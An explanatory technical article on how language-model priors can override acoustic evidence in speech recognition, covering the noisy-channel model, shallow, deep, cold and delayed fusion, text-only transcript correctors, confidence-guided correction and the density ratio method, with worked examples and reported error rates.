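# When Strong Priors Override Evidence: Language Models in Speech Recognition and Base Models in Fine-Tuning

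## What does it mean for a prior to override evidence?

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into written words. Sound alone is often not enough to identify the words, because "their" and "there" sound alike and a passing truck can drown out a syllable. So a recognizer combines the sound with statistics about which word sequences people tend to use. These statistics serve as a prior, the probability a system gives an output before it processes the input. The evidence is whatever in the input, here the recording, favors one output over another. Combining the two usually improves the transcript. But a strong enough prior can outweigh a clearly audible word, producing a transcript that reads well but is wrong. Output text that the input does not support is called hallucination.

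The same conflict arises outside speech recognition. A chatbot starts as a base model, pretrained on a broad mass of data, which its developers then train further toward some goal. The base model supplies the prior, and the further training may conflict with it. Speech recognition is a good place to study the conflict first because anyone can check the recording to hear what the speaker said.

### The noisy channel

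The usual way of thinking about the problem goes back to IBM, which started a speech group in 1972, partly out of worry that customers would one day need no more computing power. Frederick Jelinek, who soon ran the group, came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. As Jelinek (2009) recounts in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the group treated speech as a message in a noisy channel. Words go in at one end, an acoustic signal comes out at the other, and the recognizer has to work back from the signal to the words. Bayes' rule gives the recipe:

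P(words | audio) = P(audio | words) × P(words) / P(audio)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of a transcript given the audio. P(audio | words) is the likelihood, the probability of the audio if the speaker had said those words. P(words) is the prior. P(audio) is the same for every candidate transcript, so it cannot change the ranking. Without it, the posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior, and the recognizer searches for the word string with the largest product. An acoustic model estimates the likelihood, and a language model estimates the prior. IBM's group coined both names, which the field still uses.

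A language model assigns a probability to any string of words. Most models compute it by multiplying the probabilities of the string's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens before it.

For its first experiments, the IBM group used sentences from an artificial grammar, so it knew the prior exactly. Around 1978 it moved on to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence and had to estimate the prior by counting three-word sequences in text. Many valid sequences never occurred in that text, so their estimated prior was zero. A prior of zero is the most extreme case of a prior overriding evidence, because it makes the whole product zero however clear the audio is. A speaker who used such a sequence was certain to cause an error. The group addressed this with smoothing, which mixes in the counts of word pairs and single words so that unseen sequences keep some probability.

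The probabilities of long strings are tiny, so programs work with their logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less probable outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a candidate that scores one nat higher than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

### Recognizers that estimate the posterior directly

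Most recognizers in current research are end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network computes P(words | audio) without separate acoustic and language models. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) sort these designs in *End-to-End Speech Recognition* by how they align a long stretch of audio with a short string of text.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) outputs one letter or a blank for every short frame of audio, then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of "dinner", which would become "diner" without a blank between the two n's. CTC treats each frame's label as independent of the others given the audio, so it does not learn which words tend to follow which.

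A transducer drops part of that assumption. It adds a second network that takes the labels produced so far as input, and combines that network's output with the current frame of audio. Like CTC, it can produce text while the person is still speaking, which suits dictation on a phone.

An attention-based encoder-decoder, such as OpenAI's Whisper, first converts the whole recording into a sequence of vectors. Its decoder then writes the transcript token by token, giving most weight at each step to the parts of the recording most relevant to the next token. The decoder also conditions on its own earlier output, so Jurafsky and Martin describe it as essentially a conditional language model.

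Transducers and encoder-decoders learn a prior, called the internal language model, from the transcripts in their training data. This prior is a side effect of training them to predict text from both the audio and the earlier text.

A newer design, the speech LLM, starts from a much larger prior. It connects an audio encoder to a pretrained large language model, and the combination is then fine-tuned. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a model from its existing weights on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The pretraining data can be vastly larger than the fine-tuning data. In *LLMs and Speech*, Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Qwen2 pretrained on about 12 trillion tokens, while the transcripts in their larger speech collection, Loquacious, contained about 265 million tokens.

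The standard measure of speech recognition performance is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words as a percentage of the words spoken. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a caller says "i left the portable phone upstairs" and the recognizer returns "i love to portable form of stores". The full thirteen-word utterance has six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a WER of 76.9 percent. Good systems get about 1.4 percent on clean audiobooks and 25.5 percent on dinner parties recorded from across the room. WER counts every wrong word equally, whether it is obvious nonsense or a plausible word that reverses the meaning.

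No recognizer can score every possible transcript. Beam search extends several partial transcripts one step at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. A discarded transcript cannot return. Keeping a few candidates can work nearly as well as keeping many. When Schmitt and colleagues combined a CTC recognizer with a language model, the WER was 6.40 percent with one candidate, 5.87 percent with eight, and 5.82 percent with 64.

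### Adding a language model, and how much it counts

Text is far easier to collect than speech with matching transcripts. That is the main reason to train a language model on text alone and add it to the recognizer from outside. Such an external language model receives no audio at all. The common recipe adds its log probability to the recognizer's:

score(words) = log P(words | audio) + λ × log P(words)

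A log-linear combination adds the weighted log probabilities of two models. Shallow fusion does this during decoding with a recognizer and an external language model, and λ is the fusion weight. On the Loquacious test recordings, fusion with a seven-billion-parameter language model lowered the WER of Schmitt and colleagues' CTC recognizer from 6.51 percent to 5.73 percent.

Bayes' rule counts the likelihood and the prior once each, without a weight, but it assumes that both probabilities are correct. *Scaling Acoustic and Language Model Probabilities in a CSR System* (2004) gives the standard explanation for adding a weight: real models are only approximations, and engineers estimate them separately from different data. In shallow fusion, the first term isn't a likelihood, because an end-to-end recognizer already outputs a posterior. McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio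 Approach to Language Model Fusion*, write that the formula makes "no claim to direct interpretability according to probability theory". Machine translation had already moved away from a strict use of Bayes' rule. Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, showed that the noisy channel is a special case of a more general framework for combining models.

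In practice, engineers try several weights for the prior on held-out recordings and keep the one with the fewest errors, since too low a weight leaves errors the prior could have fixed and too high a weight creates new ones. When McDermott and colleagues did this for spoken search queries, with the bonus for transcript length held fixed, the word error rate was 15.84 percent at a weight of 0.15, 14.83 percent at 0.25, and 16.81 percent at 0.45.

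A strong prior can change which transcript a speech recognizer chooses. For example, a speaker might say "call Maren", and the recognizer might consider both that phrase and "call Karen", which sounds similar but is more common.

| Phrase | Recognizer | Language model | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "call Maren" | −1 | −12 | −4.6 | −7.0 |
| B: "call Karen" | −3 | −7 | −5.1 | −6.5 |

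The recognizer scores "Maren" 2 nats higher than "Karen", a factor of about 7. The language model scores "Karen" 5 nats higher, a factor of about 148. At a weight λ of 0.3, the language model's advantage shrinks to 1.5 nats, less than the recognizer's 2, so "Maren" wins. At 0.5, with the same audio, it is 2.5 nats and "Karen" wins. The two phrases tie at 2/5, or 0.4. The prior overrides the recognizer whenever λ times the language model's gap exceeds the recognizer's gap.

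### When the prior decides

Whether "Karen" is a mistake depends on what the speaker said, which the table doesn't show. If the recognizer's score is treated as a likelihood and both models are accurate, Bayes' rule also picks "Karen", because about twenty callers who produce this sound would mean Karen for each one who meant Maren. Overriding the evidence is therefore not an error in itself, and over many calls it reduces mistakes. It does harm when the prior is wrong for the case at hand (for example, this caller has a sister named Maren) or when the sum gives the prior too much weight. Shallow fusion risks the second problem because the recognizer's score already contains a prior from its training transcripts. The density ratio method subtracts an estimate of that prior.

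A speech recognizer uses a language model so that the prior can decide between words when the sound is ambiguous. This appears to happen very often. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the audio under a chosen word with silence and compared the probability of the correct word before and after, using six speech recognition models. Among single words that the models had transcribed correctly, between 33 and 49 percent, depending on the model, kept at least half of their probability (averaged over the tokens in the word). Neighboring audio may have helped, so this does not show that the models guessed those words from text alone, but it does suggest that a correct word is weak evidence that the recognizer relied on the sound of that word.

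A strong prior causes errors when it outweighs clear audio. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng et al., 2026) defines hallucination as a catastrophic failure in which "linguistic or task priors override available acoustic evidence". For example, the model may transcribe mixed Chinese and English speech in only one of the two languages, or produce a translation when a speaker says "please translate". It may also repeat a phrase over and over or omit most of what was said.

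The "task priors" include the strong tendency of a language model trained to follow instructions to do so, which can lead it to act on a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. Kuang and colleagues exclude ordinary confusions between similar sounds, so the "Maren" example would not count as a hallucination under their definition, although the arithmetic is the same. They also built their test sets from recordings on which each model had already failed, so the sets show what the failures look like but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

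Some recordings contain no evidence that favors one transcript over another. If a stretch of static is equally probable under every transcript, the likelihood cancels out and the posterior equals the prior. *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for models that take audio and text, includes a clip with no intelligible speech. Many models transcribed it anyway, some with everyday remarks and others with long statements on unrelated subjects. A few abstained or expressed uncertainty. Whisper's developers met a smaller version of the problem, described in material that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce. Many training transcripts included speakers' names, which thirty seconds of audio rarely reveals, so early models wrote down plausible names that were almost always wrong.

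Questions about a recording raise the same difficulty, since the speech can be clear and still not contain the answer. According to *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), speech LLMs operate as if the audio could answer every question. In a test with 376 questions about passages read aloud by 40 people, a model that took the audio directly had a hallucination rate of 69.8 percent. A pipeline that transcribed the audio and answered from the transcript had a similar rate, 67.7 percent.

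Missing evidence is hard to distinguish from ambiguous evidence by the scores alone. In both cases, the recognizer's scores for the leading candidates barely differ, so the language model determines the output. When the audio could be "their" or "there", one of the candidates is right, but when it is only static, the right output is no words at all. A recognizer can produce that only if silence is among its options and has a reasonable prior. Whisper's output format, for example, includes a marker for "no speech".

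This arithmetic is not specific to sound. The recognizer is one example of a task model, which is a model or training signal that ties outputs to the input or the goal. A reward in fine-tuning is another. Developers who train a language model toward a reward often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from a reference model's. This penalty may play the same role as the language model's term in the sum. In both speech recognition and fine-tuning, the questions are when a prior overrides clear evidence, when it fills in for missing evidence, and what engineers can do about either.

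## How does an outside language model put in words that nobody said?

Shallow fusion adds the language model's score at every step of the search, while the transcript is still growing. Gulcehre, Firat and colleagues (2015), in *On Using Monolingual Corpora in Neural Machine Translation*, introduced the method for translation, and speech researchers soon adopted it. Besides the two log probabilities, the usual formula has a term for length, as Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey, *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*:

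score(words) = log P(words | audio) + λ × log P(words) + γ × length

Here γ is a reward for each token. At each step of the beam search, the recognizer uses the audio and the text so far to score every possible next token, and the language model scores the same tokens from the text alone. The program adds the recognizer's score, the weighted language model score, and the reward to each candidate's running total before it decides which candidates to keep. A transcript is complete when its next token is an end marker.

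An engineer could also use the language model only to rank the recognizer's final candidates, which is called rescoring. Kannan, Wu and colleagues (2017) tried this on newspaper sentences in *An analysis of incorporating an external language model into a sequence-to-sequence model*. It helped less than fusion because the correct opening could fall out of the beam before the language model scored it. On Google's voice search, fusion lowered the word error rate from 7.7 to 7.0 percent. The recognizer had learned from 15 million transcribed utterances and the language model from about half a billion sentences, so the language model was more likely to cover rare queries.

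Early scoring can also do harm. If the language model assigns the correct words a very low score at one step, they are permanently dropped from the beam, even if the next second of audio would have confirmed them.

### Why one weight does not suit every recording

The tuned weight λ varies from one kind of speech to another. Toshniwal, Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Techniques for Language Model Integration in Encoder-Decoder Speech Recognition*, tried six values on telephone conversations and chose 0.2. Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, typically used 0.5 on newspaper sentences. According to *Minimum Word Error Rate Training with Language Model Fusion* (2021), the best weights "fluctuate dramatically" between test sets, and the best weight for one set can make results on another worse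 than using no language model.

The "call Maren" example shows why. On that clear line, λ had to stay below 0.4 for the right name to win. Suppose a second caller, on a bad line, does say "call Karen". The recognizer wrongly scores "call carrot" 2 nats higher than "call Karen", and the language model scores "call Karen" 4 nats higher than "call carrot". λ now has to be above 0.5 for "call Karen" to win, so no single value gets both calls right.

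Chorowski and Jaitly found that their recognizer was overconfident. Its training rewarded putting all the probability on one character, so sensible alternatives such as homophones got almost none, and the two terms of the sum were hard to balance. The conflict would be milder if the recognizer's scores reflected how bad the line was. If "carrot" were only half a nat ahead, for example, any λ above 0.125 would correct the second call.

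Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Fuse Step by Step*, combined Whisper with Mistral, a large language model, and gave Mistral 20 percent of the total weight for every recording. On clean audiobooks the word error rate barely changed, from 2.28 to 2.29 percent. With moderate noise it fell from 5.25 to 4.96 percent, the largest relative gain on the noisy recordings. In the heaviest noise it fell only from 47.05 to 46.98 percent. A plausible explanation is that the clean transcripts had few errors for Mistral to fix, and the noisiest had too few correct words for it to build on. Since the researchers tested only one weight, the results can't show which weight would have been best at each noise level.

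One alternative is to vary the language model's weight. The method in *Improving Contextual ASR via Multi-grained Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) increases it at tokens where the recognizer is uncertain. This helps only as far as the recognizer's uncertainty tracks its mistakes, which it doesn't when the recognizer is overconfident.

### Common words, missing words and runs of errors

The simplest error is the "Karen" one, where a common word replaces a rare word that sounds like it. Which words are rare depends on the language model's training text, so a model trained on medical reports might keep a drug name that a model trained on news would replace. The error can also start before the word is complete. Hsu and colleagues point out that a large language model can score the opening letters of common words too highly, which can push the correct candidate out of the beam.

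Toshniwal and colleagues found a hint of this in the eight transcripts left in the final beam. They measured the error rate that would result from always picking the best of the eight. On voice search, this rate was slightly worse with shallow fusion (2.4 percent) than without a language model (2.2 percent), although the top transcript improved. They suggest that fusion brings in poor transcripts that the language model scores very highly. The difference was small, and dictation showed an even smaller one in the same direction.

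Words can also go missing. A log probability is never above zero, so each added word lowers the language model's score or leaves it unchanged. This favors short transcripts regardless of the audio. Chorowski and Jaitly published the scores for one failure, a recording of a fifteen-word sentence about Nigeria's registrar and an organization that counts votes. The last column adds the two scores at their typical weight of 0.5, with no reward for length.

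| Candidate | Words | Recognizer | Language model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct sentence | 15 | −34.5 | −108.5 | −88.8 |
| "in the society is an independent organization hired to count votes" | 11 | −19.9 | −64.6 | −52.2 |
| "chase is nigeria's registrar" | 4 | −31.2 | −40.6 | −51.5 |
| "chase's nature is register" | 4 | −20.3 | −37.8 | −39.2 |
| Empty transcript | 0 | −12.5 | −3.5 | −14.3 |

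With both models, the correct sentence comes last and the empty transcript comes first. The recognizer alone already favors the empty transcript over the correct sentence by 22, and the language model adds another 52.5. A narrow beam tends to hide the fault because it discards short candidates early. With a beam of 100, the search returned the eleven-word version, which is missing the start of the sentence, and even wider beams can return the shorter ones. A more thorough search gave a worse transcript, so the fault was in the score.

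A reward for length is a clumsy fix because a reward large enough to favor the correct sentence also raises the scores of transcripts with words that nobody said. On these numbers, the correct sentence overtakes the empty transcript once the reward passes about 5 per word, but it needs more than 9 per word to overtake the eleven-word version. In Chorowski and Jaitly's tests, rewarding length led to more inserted words, and earlier researchers had seen the search loop over parts of the recording. Chorowski and Jaitly instead rewarded coverage, the number of audio frames that the decoder has attended to, so going over the same frames again adds nothing to the score. With this term and a language model based on three-word sequences, their best word error rate was 6.7 percent, against 10.6 percent without a separate language model.

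One wrong word also makes another more likely. Both models condition on the text so far, including any mistakes, but the recognizer mostly sees correct text in training, so it is rarely trained to recover from them. Chorowski and Jaitly warn that after a mistake, a recognizer may skip some words and jump to another place in the recording. The language model has no access to the recording, so its next score depends entirely on the text, including the wrong word.

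*Cold Fusion* (Sriram, Jun and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the speaker said "greer snorts and leaps". A recognizer without an outside language model wrote "through snorks and leaps", which is nonsense but keeps most of the sounds. When a language model was added by an early method called deep fusion, the output was "there is north some beliefs", which contains only English words but is further from what the speaker said. Once "there" is in the text, "is" becomes a likely next word whatever the audio contains. This is a single example from researchers who were promoting a rival method, but the mechanism is general. Hsu and colleagues describe a version specific to large language models, which assign far too high a probability to sequences that have already repeated, so the repetition can continue through the rest of the transcript.

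### Training the recognizer to use the language model

Gulcehre and colleagues already saw the limits of a fixed weight in 2015. Chinese has no words for "a" and "the", so a system translating into English may do best to rely on the language model for them. For a noun, the language model may stop the system from choosing the right translation. Their answer was deep fusion, which joins the internal states of the two networks and scales the language model's part by a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

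gate = σ(v · s + b)

Here s is the language model's current state, v and b are learned, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Both networks are pretrained, and further training adjusts only the gate and the output layer. The gate starts at about 0.26 on average. It depends only on the language model's state, so it can learn to open for articles and close for nouns, but it can't detect noise in the audio, such as a passing truck.

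Cold fusion, from Sriram and colleagues, computes the gate from the recognizer's state as well as the language model's, and uses a separate gate value for each component of the language model's contribution. The recognizer trains from scratch with a fixed language model attached, so it can rely on that model for much of the grammar and word choice. Sriram and colleagues write that the gate learns to rely more on the language model when speech is noisy. They trained the recognizer on recordings of people reading search queries aloud and tested it on recordings of people reading film transcripts. The word error rate was 43.5 percent with no language model, 37.5 percent with deep fusion and 27.5 percent with cold fusion. A recognizer trained on readings of film transcripts had an error rate of 17.6 percent.

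Sriram and colleagues didn't compare cold fusion with shallow fusion. Toshniwal and colleagues did, and the simplest method held up best. These are the word error rates in percent:

| Method | Telephone conversations | Voice search | Dictation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside language model | 22.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Shallow fusion | 21.1 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Deep fusion | 21.7 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Cold fusion | 21.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 |

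Cold fusion did produce better sets of candidates. When a second, larger language model rescored the voice search results, cold fusion improved to 5.0 percent and shallow fusion stayed at 5.3. But cold fusion ties the recognizer to its language model from the start of training, which means a lot of retraining if either one changes often. Shallow fusion needs no training, so anyone can swap in a new language model or lower λ.

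Shallow fusion still works on recent systems. Futami and Kawahara (2026), in *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested a speech LLM trained on audiobooks with recordings of company earnings calls, and shallow fusion cut the word error rate from 11.2 to 9.1 percent. It added a billion parameters and about a fifth more computing time. They also tried adding the language model's fine-tuned weight changes directly to the recognizer's weights, which requires nothing extra at run time but only reduced the error rate to 10.6 percent. The prior can be too strong in this method too, and recognition collapsed when they raised the language model's share too far.

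### Delayed fusion

Large language models are awkward to use in shallow fusion because each call takes a lot of compute and the search needs one at almost every step. The two models also tend to cut text into different tokens, so they score different pieces of text. Hori, Kocour and colleagues (2025), mostly at Apple, address both problems in *Delayed Fusion*. The recognizer first extends the partial transcripts, and the program prunes them. The language model then scores the remaining transcripts, but only up to the last complete word, after the program re-cuts that text into the language model's own tokens.

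On the harder of two audiobook test sets, a CTC recognizer alone had a word error rate of 6.41 percent. Rescoring ten finished candidates with a three-billion-parameter language model lowered the rate to 6.03 percent, and delayed fusion with the same model lowered it to 5.68 percent. Shallow fusion with that model reached 5.75 percent, but it took 2.2 times as long and also needed a recognizer retrained on the language model's tokens. With a stronger recognizer that also had an attention decoder, shallow fusion was more accurate than delayed fusion, with error rates of 5.19 and 5.35 percent.

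The delay also limits what the language model can put in, because a new word has to survive pruning on the recognizer's score before the language model scores it. Hori and colleagues present the method as faster and more convenient but didn't measure hallucination, so it is unclear how much the delay protects against it.

### Correcting the transcript without the audio

A text-only corrector has no such limit. It is a large language model that receives only a finished transcript and an instruction to fix the errors. It doesn't get the recognizer's scores, so nothing in its input distinguishes a word with strong support in the audio from a wild guess.

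Hsu and colleagues tested both fusion and correction with versions of the same language model. On clean audiobooks, fusion left Whisper's word error rate of 2.28 percent almost unchanged, while correction raised it to 3.21 percent. On medical conversations, fusion lowered the rate from 7.22 to 6.74 percent, while correction raised it to 7.49 percent. The researchers attributed most of the increase under correction to hallucination, including wrongly deleted words.

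*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of what goes wrong when a language model is simply told to correct a transcript. Given a transcribed question about where a hotel was, the model apologized that it couldn't answer. It continued one sentence from a novel with a line of its own and got stuck on the word "two" in another. The researchers then had GPT-4o first decide whether a transcript contained an error, then work through the pronunciation of possible replacements, and finally check its reasoning. This cut the overall word error rate on difficult audiobooks by up to 11.4 percent in relative terms, even though the model still had no audio. But inserted words went up in those tests, in one case from 0.93 to 1.20 percent of the words spoken.

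An overall error rate doesn't show this kind of trade. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, split every change in the word error rate into words repaired, words damaged and words inserted. Their main corrector was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts both text and audio. It corrected either its own first draft or the output of a separate recognizer, with and without the recording. The table gives the break rate, the percentage of error-free transcripts that had at least one error after correction.

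| Recordings | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Other recognizer, text only | Other recognizer, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech on science | 31.9 | 2.6 | 18.1 | 2.6 |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| English medical dictation | 12.8 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 6.9 |

When Gemini corrected its own drafts without the audio, it improved about a quarter of the faulty ones. But it could also introduce errors into correct drafts, so the overall effect depends on how many were correct to begin with. On the synthetic speech, 79 percent of the drafts were correct, and text-only correction more than doubled the word error rate. On the audiobooks and medical dictation, the word error rate hardly changed, so that number alone would not reveal the transcripts that correction had broken.

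The errors tend to affect the words that matter most. In the medical dictation, "loss of hair" became "loss of hearing". When the speaker named oxiconazole, an antifungal, the recognizer wrote "oxyconosol", and the text-only corrector changed it to OxyContin, an opioid. On the synthetic speech, text-only correction lowered the share of technical terms transcribed correctly from 69.0 to 66.1 percent.

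Access to the audio reduced damage in every comparison with Gemini, but its effect on repairs depended on which system had produced the transcript. With the separate recognizer's medical transcripts, repaired words rose from 2.06 to 3.31 percent of the words spoken, and "see you soon" became the correct "seizure". With Gemini's own drafts, repairs fell slightly. The researchers suggest that processing the same recording a second time added no new information. Some useful guesses were also lost. For example, the text-only corrector had correctly changed "forxa" to the diabetes drug Forxiga, but the version with audio left the error in place.

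The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of audio, because the instructions changed too. The text-only instructions were stricter and included leaving doubtful passages alone, so the wording probably doesn't explain the extra damage without audio, but it may explain part of the difference in repairs. Gemini may also have ignored its draft and transcribed the recording again. The result doesn't hold for every model. Voxtral, an open-weight model that rarely edits anything, showed no consistent drop in damage when given audio. Even with the recording, GPT Audio introduced errors into 21.3 and 31.4 percent of the correct transcripts on two of the three collections.

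### Telling the corrector which words are doubtful

A simpler option is to pass on the recognizer's confidence with its words. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to correct transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease. In one test sentence, "cub bear teased his papa", the recognizer got every word right and gave "teased" a confidence of 0.99. The corrector, which saw only the text, changed it to "asked". Its training data contained 424 occurrences of forms of "ask" and 7 of forms of "tease". This 61-to-1 ratio favors "asked" by about 4 nats, and the corrector had no acoustic score to weigh against it.

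The researchers then trained a second version with a confidence score in brackets after each word, and this version did not change "teased". On TORGO, a collection of impaired speech not used in training, the word error rate was 10.83 percent before correction, 20.01 percent after text-only correction, and 10.58 percent after correction with confidence scores. A simpler rule, which ran the text-only corrector only when at least one word's confidence fell below 60 percent, gave 10.73 percent. Confidence scores prevented nearly all of the damage on TORGO but added very little improvement, and the 10.58 percent result came from the best of twelve ways of computing them.

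On sentences that many participants had read aloud, the text-only corrector did slightly better than the one with confidence scores, cutting the word error rate from 15.64 to 4.69 percent rather than 4.95 percent. Many of those sentences were probably in its training data, so its prior was right for them.

The method also depends on accurate confidence scores, which are hard to get from an overconfident recognizer. When Hernandez and colleagues applied the same corrector to Whisper's transcripts of TORGO, the word error rate ranged from 8.51 to 15.40 percent depending on how they computed the confidence. Without correction, it was 8.64 percent.

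## Why subtract the prior of the training domain, and how well does it work?

Neither tuning the fusion weight nor passing on confidence scores removes one source of error, the prior that the recognizer learned from its training transcripts. An outside language model adds a second prior, which speech researchers call double counting.

Bayes' rule makes the first prior visible. The source domain is the kind of data the recognizer learned from, and the target domain is the kind it has to transcribe. If the recognizer has learned its source domain well, its score breaks down like this:

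log P(words | audio) = log P(audio | words) + log P_source(words) − log P(audio)

Shallow fusion adds λ × log P_target(words) to this score, so the total contains two priors. If the domains share a bias, such as one toward common names, it counts twice. The source prior also still favors wording that the new speakers don't use. Peyghan and colleagues say this leaves shallow fusion biased toward the source domain.

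In the "call Maren" example, the recognizer scored "Maren" 2 nats above "Karen". Suppose that a language model trained on the transcripts used to train the recognizer scores "call Maren" at −11 and "call Karen" at −8. If the recognizer fully absorbed that prior, its score already includes 3 nats in favor of "Karen", so the sound alone favors "Maren" by 5 nats. Shallow fusion at a weight of 0.5 adds another 2.5 nats in favor of "Karen", and the wrong name wins by 0.5 nats.

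### Dividing out the old prior

The remedy is older than end-to-end recognition. Earlier recognizers treated speech as a path through a series of states, each covering part of a speech sound, and they needed the probability of a short frame of audio given a state. Neural networks are good at the reverse, the probability of a state given the audio. The hybrid model, which Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan set out in 1994, converts one into the other by dividing by the state's prior:

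P(state | frame) / P(state) = P(frame | state) / P(frame)

Silence, for example, might make up much of the training data, so the network would be biased toward silence whenever a frame is unclear. Dividing by the prior removes that bias. P(frame) is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which state is chosen.

McDermott and colleagues, at Google, applied the same step to whole transcripts. They start by solving Bayes' rule for the likelihood in the source domain:

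P_source(audio | words) = P_source(words | audio) × P_source(audio) / P_source(words)

The target domain has an equation of the same form. If a given sentence sounds the same in both domains, the two likelihoods are equal, and setting them equal gives the posterior for the target domain:

P_target(words | audio) = k × P_source(words | audio) × P_target(words) / P_source(words)

Here k is P_source(audio) / P_target(audio), which is the same for every candidate transcript and drops out of the ranking. The ratio of the two priors gives the density ratio method its name. With logarithms, division becomes subtraction, and the score used in decoding is

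score(words) = log P_source(words | audio) + λ_T × log P_target(words) − λ_S × log P_source(words) + γ × length

The derivation sets both weights to 1 and γ to 0, but in practice engineers tune all three. The method leaves the recognizer unchanged and adds only a language model trained on the recognizer's training transcripts.

This is how the example comes out with both weights at 0.5 and no reward for length:

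| Phrase | Recognizer | Target language model | Source language model | Shallow fusion | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "call Maren" | −1 | −12 | −11 | −7.0 | −1.5 |
| B: "call Karen" | −3 | −7 | −8 | −6.5 | −2.5 |

Subtraction restores "Maren", which now leads by 1 nat. If both weights equal w, its lead is 2 − 2w nats, so it wins at any weight below 1, whereas under shallow fusion it lost at any weight above 0.4. At exactly 1 the phrases tie, because the sound favors "Maren" by 5 nats and the target prior favors "Karen" by 5. Subtraction doesn't protect a word just because it is rare. If the target language model favored "Karen" by 6 nats, "Karen" would win under the full Bayesian score, and that would be the right choice if the models were accurate.

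Ordinary classifiers need the same correction when the mix of classes changes. If a disease affects 1 in 100 patients at the hospital where a classifier was trained and 1 in 10 at the hospital that uses it, the probability of each class needs rescaling by the ratio of its new rate to its old one. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers' probabilities are often overconfident and need calibrating. Contrastive decoding uses a related subtraction when a language model generates text.

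### What has to be true for this to work

McDermott and colleagues list six assumptions:

1. The source domain has some true joint distribution of text and audio.
2. The target domain has another one.
3. The recognizer captures the source posterior, P_source(words | audio), reasonably well.
4. The two language models capture the source and target priors reasonably well.
5. The probability of the audio given the words is roughly the same in both domains.
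6. Nobody knows the target posterior.

The first two and the last only set up the problem. The other three can fail.

The fifth is the most fragile. A recognizer trained on audiobooks may have to transcribe phone calls, where the same sentence has a narrower frequency range, background noise and a less careful speaker. The equation for the target posterior is then missing a factor, P_target(audio | words) / P_source(audio | words), which differs from one transcript to the next and can't be estimated from text. *An Empirical Study of Language Model Integration for Transducer based Speech Recognition* (Zheng, An and colleagues, 2022) says that the formula can't be used unless the domains match acoustically, and *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) lists the same condition. In practice, people also use the formula on domains that match only roughly.

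The third assumption can fail even when the transcripts are accurate, because the formula depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and an overconfident recognizer makes those gaps too large.

The fourth has a further problem, because a language model trained on the transcripts estimates the prior in the transcripts, which may differ from the prior that the recognizer learned from them. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) points out that the two models share no parameters, and estimates the prior from the recognizer itself instead. In practice, someone who downloads a recognizer also often has no access to its training transcripts.

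### From YouTube to voice search

Google's experiment used a transducer with about 340 million parameters, trained on 190,000 hours of YouTube audio with transcripts from filtered video captions. The test set contained about 7,500 spoken queries from Google's Voice Search, about eight hours of audio, and a second set of about the same size was used to tune the weights. The source and target language models had about 30 million parameters each. The source model was trained on the YouTube transcripts, and the target model on the text of 21 million voice queries.

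The two kinds of text were very different. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On voice queries, the YouTube language model had a perplexity of 36.5 and the Voice Search model had 11.1, a difference of about 1.2 nats per token.

These are the results on the test queries, as percentages of the words spoken:

| Method | Substituted | Deleted | Inserted | WER |
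|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizer alone | 9.6 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 17.5 |
| Shallow fusion | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| Density ratio, equal weights | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Density ratio, separate weights | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 12.5 |

The same recognizer had a word error rate of 11.3 percent on YouTube audio, so adding text without any voice-query audio closed most of the gap between the domains.

Nearly all of the best density ratio setting's 2-point advantage over shallow fusion came from fewer missing words and fewer extra ones. This is a little surprising, because double counting sounds like a problem of choosing the wrong word, so one would expect subtraction to reduce substitutions. Shallow fusion had already brought substitutions down to 5.8 percent, and the best density ratio setting only reached 5.7. With equal weights, the density ratio method made more substitutions than shallow fusion.

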